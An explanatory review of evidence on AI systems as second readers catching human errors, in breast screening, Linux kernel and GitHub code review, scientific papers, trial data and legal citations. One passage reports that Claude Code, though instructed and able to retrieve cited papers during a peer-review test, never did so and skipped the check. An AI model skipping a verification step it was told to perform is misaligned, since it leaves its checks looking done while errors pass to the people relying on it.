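The clearest change is the drop in false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval*, an early program placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of 31 women who later had interval cancers, but it also marked 73 of 89 women without cancer. PRAIM's program showed an alert in 0.9% of examinations. Its radiologists dealt with about 10 false alerts for each cancer, compared with the 2,000 to 4,000 false marks that Lehman and colleagues estimated for each extra cancer. If the other radiologist would have caught half of the 204 cancers anyway, there were still only about 21 false alerts for each extra cancer.

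The programs have also become more accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. Working alone, the system detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was nearly as high. Both percentages are low because the count included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Accuracy and the number of alerts are hard to separate, because a stricter threshold would have reduced the early programs' alerts, but the software was so inaccurate that most of the useful marks would probably have been lost too.

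Further gains in accuracy may not help much, because they may be limited to cancers that radiologists already catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%.

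The workflow changed only modestly from CAD, under which radiologists were already supposed to read the image before looking at the marks. PRAIM added a rule that the program alert radiologists only when its assessment differed from theirs and its confidence was high. MASAI went further by showing radiologists the risk score before they read the image. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

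Hernström and colleagues note that two other studies of newer programs found only 4% to 5% more cancers. In one, the AI mainly sent suspicious cases to a meeting of radiologists. They suggest that the workflow may explain MASAI's larger increase, but the software also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether the workflow was responsible.

Saved time is a less likely explanation for MASAI's result, because no examination received more readings than it would have in the comparison group, and most received one fewer. Radiologists may have been less tired or spent longer on difficult images, but Hernström and colleagues do not report reading times. In PRAIM, radiologists did spend less time on examinations labelled "normal", but the researchers could not measure reading times in the comparison group.

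The two generations also worked in different settings. American radiologists in the 2015 study recalled about 9% of women, while radiologists in MASAI recalled about 2%. The lower recall rate may leave more cancers for a computer to find. MASAI shows that the combination of scores, marks and fewer readings found more cancers than two radiologists alone, but it cannot show how much each part contributed. PRAIM's counts come closer to isolating the effect of the alerts. Measuring that effect properly would mean withholding some alerts at random, which would be hard to justify when one in 11 alerts leads to a cancer diagnosis.

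## Does AI code review leave fewer bugs in software?

In code review, programmers read a colleague's change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. On the website GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers comment on it and decide whether to accept it.

Reviewers' misses are easier to count in software than in medicine. A bug that gets through review often surfaces later, when a program crashes or gives a wrong answer, and someone traces it to the change that caused it. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, record the faulty change in a line that begins "Fixes:". Anyone can run an AI reviewer on those old changes and count how many of the bugs it flags.

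### Sashiko and the bugs that people missed

In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (March 2026), Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. It reads every change that developers send to the kernel's main mailing list and several others. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and works in several stages so that the model looks at each change from different angles. Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs with "Fixes:" lines, without removing the hard ones, and it found 53% of the 1,000.

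Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, so the 53% is already Sashiko's catch rate for bugs that humans miss and can be used directly in the first section's formula. If developers fixed everything Sashiko found and added no new bugs, about half as many bugs would get through. If they read 60% of the flags and correctly fixed 90% of the errors in those flags, as in the first section's example, the reduction would be 29%.

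The test can't show whether Sashiko is better than a human reviewer, because it includes only bugs that human reviewers missed. People would score zero on it however good they were, so Sashiko's score doesn't support the suggestion in the project's documentation that it is in some sense already above the human level. If a batch of changes contains 100 bugs and reviewers catch 70, a 53% score means that Sashiko finds about 16 of the other 30. It might also find all of the 70, or none, so it could catch anywhere from 16% to 86% of the bugs overall. A team that replaced its reviewers with Sashiko because of the 53% score could end up with far more bugs than before.

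Gushchin notes that many of the 1,000 bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code. If a fifth of the 1,000 were impossible to spot, Sashiko found 66% of the rest. But its score had risen from the low 30s in a couple of months as the models and instructions improved. If the team refined the instructions using the same bugs, Sashiko would probably do worse on new ones. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for a model to find too.

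Gushchin said false alarms were much harder to measure. A later fix proves that a change contained a bug, but there is no similar proof that a change is clean. If Sashiko flags a problem that nobody has fixed, it may be a false alarm or an undiscovered bug. Gushchin asked the kernel's developers for a vetted set of faultless changes to test on. In the meantime, the team read some of Sashiko's reviews by hand. According to the documentation, false positives are "well within 20% range", and most of them fall in a grey zone.

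### Should developers have to answer every comment?

Two days after the announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, submitted nine related changes to it. Andrew Morton, who decides what goes into that part of the kernel, pointed out that Sashiko's review included questions about them. *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes how this led to an argument that could matter to many other parts of the kernel.

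Morton would accept a set of changes, and half a day later Sashiko would list possible bugs in it. He first suggested waiting a day or two so that authors could read the AI review. He then wrote that he would not accept a set until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every question the review raised. He would also hold back any set that Sashiko had failed to load into its own copy of the code.

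Stoakes (2026) objected that about half of Sashiko's output was noise. He had just spent a 13-hour day revising three sets of changes, two of which had failed to load in Sashiko even though they fitted the real code. Morton (2026) answered that the first rule is not to add bugs. He wrote that a 50% hit rate was more than enough to justify the time spent checking its comments, and that it was worth taking less code into the kernel if that code had fewer bugs.

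Morton then searched his emails for mentions of Sashiko. Authors had replied that the code needed changing in 22 cases and that it did not in 2, and 1 reply was unclear. A few more authors said the problem was in other code, and 10 to 15 had not replied yet. Morton called this a really high hit rate. Stoakes (2026) calculated the rate as 22 of 35, or about 63%, and pointed out that it was the share of reviews with at least one correct comment. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

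The two ways of counting can give very different answers. If a review contains *k* comments and each is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is valid is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 50%, that comes to 75% for a review with two comments and 88% for one with three. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, extracted 466 comments from 204 reviews of memory-management changes, or about 2.3 per review. Morton's count comes to 63% if every unanswered review was worthless and 88% (22 of 25) if those are excluded, which is roughly what one would expect if Stoakes was right.

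Morton's count covers only reviews he chose to mention to the author, and he may have picked the more worrying ones. Authors who knew he might refuse their work also had a reason to change the code whether or not they agreed with the review.

Still, a precision of 50% is high for a filter that looks for rare errors. The best radiology pipeline described earlier reached 16%. By the rule for setting thresholds, one wasted check per useful one is well worth accepting if a check takes a minute and a kernel bug can crash a server. Stoakes replied that many checks take much longer. Some of the reported problems were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered, and the experts were already overworked. He also expected that a newcomer might repeatedly revise a change to satisfy comments that were wrong, and that Sashiko would raise new points each time it ran. A later version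 of its documentation confirms that it may find different bugs in the same change.

Neither man wanted to do without the tool. Stoakes was already using it in his own reviews, and proposed that maintainers consider only comments marked critical or high in severity, and only if they could check them quickly. Gushchin also thought it was reasonable to demand answers to the severe comments but not to every comment. Morton does not seem to have kept to his strictest condition. In July 2026 he accepted a set of 33 changes from Stoakes for testing even though Sashiko could not load it.

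Other developers were more satisfied. One who posts on LWN as pbonzini (2026) wrote that most of the colleagues he had consulted found the false alarms acceptable. He added that human reviewers also raise false alarms, but these are called questions. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his patch sets, including a few small bugs.

Some of the noise is correct comments sent to the wrong person. Sashiko reads the code around a change, so it also flags older bugs. In the analysis of 204 reviews, 19% contained comments about such bugs. In those reviews, these comments made up 28% of the text on average and added about 19 lines. They give the developer who submitted the change extra work on somebody else's mistake, but the kernel may still benefit. According to a message quoted by Stoakes, Kiryl Shutsemau submitted six fixes in May 2026 for older bugs that Sashiko had flagged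 while reviewing a different set of changes.

False alarms could also do harm if developers believe them. An LWN reader, iabervon (2026), argued that catching half of the bugs would not improve the code if developers added twice as many while responding to Sashiko's other comments. These added bugs are the *n* in the first section's formula. The test on 1,000 old bugs did not measure them, because nobody acted on the comments. Another reader thought the worry was overblown and had yet to see Sashiko insist on a bug that wasn't real. Kernel developers are probably harder to mislead than most people, since they know the code well and can often test a claim by running the code.

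### What developers do with the comments

There is much more data on CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to, across 239 projects. They developed response categories by hand from a sample of 297, then used GPT-5.1 to classify the rest.

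| Developer's response | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Asked colleagues about it | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected it as redundant or off-topic | 2,585 | 8.3% |
| Rejected it as valid but unwanted | 7,345 | 23.6% |

Developers therefore rejected 56.3% of the comments, but fewer than half of those rejections were because the problem did not exist. The last row covers comments that made a reasonable point but did not fit the developer's plans. For example, CodeRabbit recommended handling errors in a new function, and the developer replied that the code was only a prototype. The table may also explain why Gushchin put Sashiko's false alarms below 20% while Stoakes put them near 50%. Counting only comments that are plainly wrong gives a much lower figure than counting every comment that the developer had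 no use for.

These percentages are weak evidence about CodeRabbit's comments in general, because developers replied to only 9% of the 332,693 comments it had written in those projects. Developers may fix the code when they agree with a comment, or ignore it when they think it useless, without replying. CodeRabbit also learns from replies, which gives developers a reason to answer when it is wrong. The labelling probably overstates rejection too, because Lin and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed an intention to act or addressed another person.

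More encouragingly, the accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month from September 2023 to September 2025, or about 12.5 points overall. A shrinking share of the rejected comments were invalid, and a growing share clashed with what the developer intended. Newer models probably make even fewer plainly wrong comments, but a better model can't adjust its review for a throwaway prototype unless somebody tells it the code is one.

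In an earlier study, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of missing replies by looking at the code itself. They examined AI reviewers that projects run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. They took 4,486 comments from the four most-used tools and 1,166 from people working on the same projects in the same period. They used one language model to classify whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to check whether the code's author had followed it before the project accepted the change.

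Authors followed 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. The two tools that commented on particular lines did better than the two that commented on whole files. Part of the gap between humans and AI came from comments that only summarised the code or gave advice too general to act on, which made up 40% of the most popular tool's comments. Among specific suggestions, authors still followed about 75% of those from humans and about 25% of those from the best tool, an early CodeRabbit product.

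Most of these tools ran on models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison with people was also not quite fair, because a human reviewer can usually block a change until the author responds, while an AI comment is easy to skip. This may be an argument for Morton's rule, which would close the gap in how often developers respond but would also make them respond to comments that are wrong.

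### Getting rid of the false alarms

Many false alarms arise because the reviewer lacks information that isn't in the code. CodeRabbit once warned of an endless loop in code that loads one page of results after another. The developer explained that the server signals when there are no more pages, so the loop would stop.

More context can also help a model find real problems. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, using 339 pieces of code written by AI agents. They had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each piece with a reference solution and write comments on what was wrong, 882 in total. Reviewers based on the same model then looked for these problems without seeing the solution. The reviewers found 23% of them when they saw only the change and the surrounding code, 26% when they also had the full record of the agent's work, and 30% when they had an organised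 summary of that record with links to the evidence.

In one case, the record showed the agent had assumed its new function would respect developers' custom settings. The reviewer tested this assumption and found it was false. People rarely leave such a detailed record, but a programmer could write down the main assumptions behind a change. The low percentages should be read with some caution, because a solution can differ from the reference without being wrong.

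A language model can also screen the alarms that other software raises. Static analysis tools scan code for likely bugs without running it. They tend to warn about anything that looks like it could go wrong, including situations that can never occur. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied such a tool at Tencent, a Chinese technology company where developers must check every alarm by hand. The study collected 433 alarms about three common kinds of bug, such as dividing by zero. Reviewers at the company had spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm, and had judged 328 false and 105 real.

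Du and colleagues then tried several ways of using language models to sort real alarms from false ones. The best method combined a model with further analysis of whether the program could ever reach the faulty state. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, while keeping most of the real ones. Across all methods, checking an alarm took between 2 seconds and 2 minutes and cost at most 12 cents.

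If the screen had kept all 105 real alarms, between 7 and 20 false ones would have remained, and the share of alarms that were real would have risen from 24% to between 84% and 94%. Checking all 433 alarms by hand takes 72 to 144 hours, while checking the remaining 112 to 125 would take about 19 to 42. Developers who can't get through all their alarms might then find more bugs with the same tool.

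The screen can dismiss alarms that point to real bugs. With 105 real bugs, each percentage point of lost sensitivity means missing about one more. Tencent normally reduces this risk by having a second person check every alarm that the first dismisses. A company using the screen could keep some of that protection by having people check a random sample of the alarms it removes. The screen also can't find bugs that the older tool missed. Du and colleagues tested it on old alarms and excluded some because the surrounding code was incomplete, so real use would probably be somewhat harder.

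### A million pull requests

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 207 GitHub projects as they adopted AI reviewers. It divided 1.02 million pull requests into three periods for each project: before any AI reviewer took part, after the first language model did, and after the first AI agent did. The study defines an agent as a reviewer that can look up other parts of the project and run tools before it comments.

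Decisions became faster in two of the three groups of projects. In projects that adopted agents quickly after little earlier use of AI, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 days per 1,000 lines of code to 5.9. In projects with gradual adoption, it fell from 8.5 to 6.0. In the third group, which had used language models heavily from early on, it started at 5.4 days and did not change significantly.

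Dividing review time by the number of lines can make reviews of large changes look faster than they were. A 200-line change that waits two days counts as 10 days per 1,000 lines, while a 1,000-line change that waits four days counts as only 4. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which could explain part of their advantage over reviews by people alone. Change size is a weaker explanation for the improvement over time, because the share of large changes stayed about the same and fewer pull requests waited more than two days.

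Quality did not improve along with speed, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure quality by counting bugs. They counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process:

- the decision took more than two days
- the change exceeded 500 lines
- reviewers asked for revisions more than three times
- the description was empty or gave no context
- nobody but the author took part
- one reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests

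In the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of the pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one of these signs, compared with 78% to 94% of those with a language model or agent involved.

Most of that difference comes from the last sign, which was present in 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of those with a language model and 53% of those with an agent. When people review code, relying on one colleague may well mean that nobody else gives a view. But an AI tool that reads every pull request reviews all of every author's work, so it triggers this sign automatically, however good its comments are. The fifth sign can miss a problem, because an AI reviewer counts as a participant and a change that no second person has looked at therefore no longer counts as unreviewed. So the rate of warning signs, though higher with AI, is poor evidence of whether AI made reviews better or worse.

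In 75% to 95% of cases where an agent commented first or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection by posting a summary of the change, and a person then added one short remark. In an example that Zhong and colleagues quote, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then accepted the change. The data don't show whether these short remarks are a sensible use of a busy person's time or a sign of complacency, with nobody checking the code properly.

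The study also cannot show that AI reviewers caused the faster decisions. Each project chose when to adopt them and which pull requests to use them on, and may have given them more of the changes that people would have approved quickly anyway. Much else also changed between 2022 and 2026, including how much of the code AI had written. Zhong and colleagues adjusted some of their analyses for the size and type of each change and for reviewers' experience, but could not adjust for how difficult or risky a change was.

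Projects that label fixes as the Linux kernel does, with a "Fixes:" line naming the change that introduced the bug, could count how many accepted changes later needed fixing. But comparing the totals before and after a project adopts an AI filter would be misleading. People have had less time to find bugs in recent changes, so those changes look cleaner than old ones. A tool like Sashiko also finds old bugs, and each fix adds a "Fixes:" line, so the number of recorded bugs could rise while the code improves.

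A randomized test would avoid both problems. Sashiko could send its comments on a randomly chosen half of the changes and withhold them for the rest. After a year or two, the developers would count how many changes in each half had needed a fix. If 10% of changes needed a fix without the comments and 7% did with them, a test with about 1,400 changes in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kernel developers accept that many changes within weeks.

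## What has happened in research and law?

A mistake in a published paper, like a bug in released software, has already got past the people who checked it. Authors later correct or retract some of these papers, which gives researchers real errors to test filters on.

### Errors in published papers

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues built such a test, called SPOT. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields, including faulty proofs and duplicated images. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, either in reply to a critic or by withdrawing the paper. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched one of the 91.

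The precision figure is hard to interpret because SPOT counts a flag as false unless it matches a listed error, and most papers have only one listed error. Son and colleagues thought the models were very unlikely to be finding real errors outside the list. A later study gives some reason to doubt this.

For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. One call to the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or inconsistent numbers, and a second call removed false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and judged 263 correct, a precision of 83.2%. To measure sensitivity, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

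If both rates hold for all 2,500 papers, the average paper contains about 6.5 real mistakes (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60). If papers in other fields have similar numbers of mistakes, SPOT's scoring would count most of the real mistakes a checker found as false alarms. But the researchers rated only 86 of the 263 mistakes in AI papers as potentially substantive, while SPOT's errors all led to a correction or retraction.

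The 83.2% figure may slightly overstate precision. Bianchi and colleagues evaluated their own checker, and they drew the 60 papers from those where it had already flagged something potentially substantive. High precision is also easier to reach when nearly every paper contains several errors.

Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reused the 29 mathematical errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into parts and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

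The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates progress since 2025. In the original test, o3 found 62.6% of the mathematical errors in at least one of four attempts, and its overall score was low partly because it found none of the duplicated images. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. They did not report precision.

Authors' use of PAT gives better evidence of whether errors get fixed. Two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, offered authors one PAT review before the submission deadline, and PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers. In surveys with 857 responses, 12% of STOC authors and 35% of ICML authors said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One of them, Vijay Vazirani, reported fixing a fatal bug in an algorithm just in time. However, satisfied authors may have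 been more likely to respond. Only 56% of the STOC group and 65% of the ICML group said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

Two tests from November 2026 used planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system, and 11 systems together found 93. All 11 missed the other seven, though the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500 if their misses had been independent. All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that all measures had been reported, and no system flagged its absence.

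Litvak did not measure false alarms. The 11 systems wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers, so benefiting from all 93 catches would have required reading an average of about 364 comments per paper, many of them presumably duplicates.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and also gave each system clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly wrong, although language models did much of the judging and the count left out doubtful flags. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

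Instructions mattered here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, and 45% when they gave it detailed instructions.

| Test | Errors | Best system | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real | o3 | 21.1% | 94% of flags matched no listed error |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 17% of flags, on other papers |
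| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematical | PAT | 89.7% | Not reported |
| Litvak | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | Skepthical | 70.6% | 3% of flags clearly wrong |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 13% of flags clearly wrong |

The best systems now find most of the errors in tests like these, which they did not do in early 2025. But none of the 2026 tests measured both sensitivity and precision on mistakes that authors had made themselves.

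### Comments on reviewers' drafts

AI filters can also check peer reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial covering 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send them private comments. These suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might already answer the reviewer's questions, or suggested rewording unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the comments.

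Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. A language model counted about 12,200 of the 69,836 suggestions as adopted, or just under 18%.

To judge quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from those in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result shows that reviews usually improved when reviewers followed most of the advice, which only a minority did. The two researchers also didn't compare these revisions with those that reviewers in the control group made unprompted.

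The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to receive comments and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence either way about the quality of the decisions, because the acceptance rate would stay the same if better reviews led the conference to reject ten flawed papers and accept ten sound ones instead. The trial did not measure how many errors remained in the accepted papers.

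Most of the comments concerned vague wording, so they were also unlikely to remove many errors. The system rarely pointed out a reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper, because its instructions required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage.

### Relevant papers that people had excluded

Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, first read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers are relevant. If they wrongly exclude a relevant paper at this stage, they will probably never look at it again. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions with those of two or three inexpensive language models on 1,044 papers from six software engineering reviews.

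The models flagged four relevant papers that people had excluded. One was a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, which was relevant to a review of time pressure in software engineering. Two people had separately read the abstract and excluded the paper, but both models marked it as relevant.

Four papers is a modest gain, about 3% of the roughly 130 that people had included. To find them, someone would have had to reread about 63 abstracts that people had excluded but at least one model had not. Only about one in 16 of those abstracts was useful, but rereading an abstract takes only a minute or two.

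The models also wrongly excluded papers in 45 cases. Some of their reasons were odd, for example that a study at Volvo Trucks did not take place in the software industry. If the models can only add papers to the human selection, these mistakes do no harm. If they replace a human screener, the review could lose far more relevant papers than it gains. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend using models to double-check human decisions, though their method couldn't detect relevant papers that both people and models had excluded.

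### Cleaning trial data

Before a drug company analyses a clinical trial, reviewers look for inconsistencies in the patients' records, such as a medicine that doesn't fit the side effect it was supposed to treat, and send the hospital a query about each one. Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) tested Octozi, a product that flags these inconsistencies, in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning*. Ten experienced reviewers spent 30 minutes checking records in a spreadsheet and then 30 minutes checking similar records with Octozi. The share of wrong decisions fell from 54.67% to 8.48%.

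All three researchers work for Octozi, which makes the product. Counts reconstructed from the published percentages show a less dramatic improvement in finding errors.

| | Spreadsheet | Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Real inconsistencies found | 29 | 96 |
| Real inconsistencies missed | 5 | 12 |
| Sound entries wrongly flagged | 36 | 7 |
| Sound entries correctly passed | 5 | 109 |
| All decisions | 75 | 224 |

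Sensitivity hardly changed, at 85% with the spreadsheet and 89% with Octozi. Nearly all the improvement in the error rate came from reviewers raising fewer false alarms. That is still valuable, because hospital staff have to answer every query. Reviewers also got through three times as many entries in the same time.

Even the drop in false alarms may be partly an artefact. The researchers had planted inconsistencies in 10% of the data, yet 45% of the spreadsheet decisions concerned faulty entries. The reviewers probably recorded mainly the entries that looked suspicious, so the count would leave out many sound entries they had checked but not recorded. Including those would lower the 54.67%. The reviewers also used the spreadsheet first, after a ten-minute briefing, and practised on known errors before using Octozi, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

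By itself, the software found 97.5% of the inconsistencies with a precision of 77.2%, while reviewers using it found 88.9% with a precision of 93.2%. The reviewers seem to have rejected most of its false alarms, along with some correct flags. The records were synthetic, so this trade-off might differ with real ones.

### Invented citations in court

Language models asked for legal authorities sometimes invent cases, with plausible names and page numbers. These errors should be among the easiest to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in seconds. Yet American judges have sanctioned lawyers in dozens of cases for filing AI-assisted work without checking it properly, according to Carrier Management (2026).

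One of the best-documented failures involved lawyers defending Anthropic against a lawsuit by several music publishers. In May 2025, one of the lawyers explained to the court how a citation error got into an expert witness's testimony. According to *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), a colleague had found a real and relevant article through Google. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

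The legal team then checked the citation by hand. They confirmed that the linked article supported the testimony and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they missed the wrong title and authors, as well as wording errors that Claude had introduced into two other citations. Comparing the title and authors with those on the article would have been easier than judging whether it supported the testimony. The lawyers may have paid less attention to the title because the link led to the right article.

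In an order quoted by Libertarian Guide, the judge wrote that it was unclear how a complete change of title could have escaped a manual check, and struck out part of the expert's declaration. Fortune (2025) reports that the judge had called the matter "very serious and grave" at an earlier hearing.

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, apologised for invented citations and other errors in an emergency bankruptcy motion. According to the firm's letter to the judge, quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the training included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Carrier Management adds that someone had not followed the firm's policy of verifying AI output and that a second review also missed the errors.

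The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Earlier in the year its own lawyers had apologised for missing invented material that a lawyer at another firm had put into a joint filing.

Sometimes the second reader has little time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said the brief had arrived at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

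A check can also find an error without leading to a proper correction. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The cases were real, so a search for their names would have found nothing wrong. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

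Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each other's citations, but relying on them to catch errors is expensive. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a lawyer's case as a penalty, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. These examples can't show how often law firms' checks fail, because invented citations removed before filing don't make the news.

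### Looking up a fact or asking for a judgement

Software can check whether a case exists by searching a database. Checking whether the case supports the lawyer's argument requires a person or a model to read it and make a judgement. The first check should be far more reliable, provided it runs.

Zubeldia and colleagues found that models often skip checking cited sources when they can choose. Their own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the cited paper for every key claim that relies on one. They compared it with Claude Code, an AI agent that had similar instructions and access to a large archive of papers. Claude Code never retrieved a cited paper. Like the lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, it was able and instructed to verify sources, but it could skip the step. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 27% of the citation errors and Skepthical found 47%.

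Forced retrieval did not help with the machine-learning papers, where Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had probably learned enough of that literature in training to detect many errors without retrieving the papers. Even with the cited paper retrieved, Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors in both fields. Many of these errors misstated what a real paper had found, so after retrieving the paper, a model still had to judge whether the claim matched it.

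Checking arithmetic is closer to a lookup, because a program can recompute a number and compare the result. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors by writing and running short programs, while the same model found 79% in a single call without tools.

Lookups can also raise false alarms if the software searches badly. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that caught 67 of 68 planted broken citations and cross-references with no false alarms. But when the tool checked 27 real papers, it produced 1,334 warnings about whether references existed, about 49 per paper. Most came from papers whose references lacked a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, so the tool had to search by title and often matched the wrong work. Legal citations should be easier to match because they normally include a volume and page number.

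At the other extreme, a model can judge a whole paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* gave three open models the full text of published articles and asked whether the articles contained clear errors.

All three models returned a yes for most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every one, according to the 2026 study. Those answers may have been technically correct, since the GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of AI papers. But a flag on a particular formula is more useful to an editor than an answer that is nearly always yes.

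## Which ways of adding a check have evidence behind them?

A team that can't get a better model can change how it uses its current one. Using separate prompts for detection and verification, as in the radiology proofreading test, can remove false alarms before anyone sees them. A team can also change when people see the flags and what they must do about them. The evidence for these changes is mixed.

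### Judging before seeing the model's answer

If people commit to an answer before seeing the model's output, its mistakes can't influence that answer. This should reduce automation bias and keep the two checks more independent. A filter that reads finished work follows this order, but many tools give feedback while people are still deciding.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether it matters if radiologists see an AI's flags before or after making their own provisional diagnoses. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 animal X-rays. Eleven saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after making provisional diagnoses. The first group marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for the second.

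Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% when the flags were shown first and 90% when people made their own judgement first. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the group that saw the flags from the start did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with that group following the AI more.

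The radiologists who judged first also rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 decisions. Going by the published rates, they accepted only about one in ten flags for findings they had not already marked. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists also read the images first but accepted 48% of the safety-net alerts. Those alerts were much rarer, and radiologists had to respond to each one, which may explain the difference.

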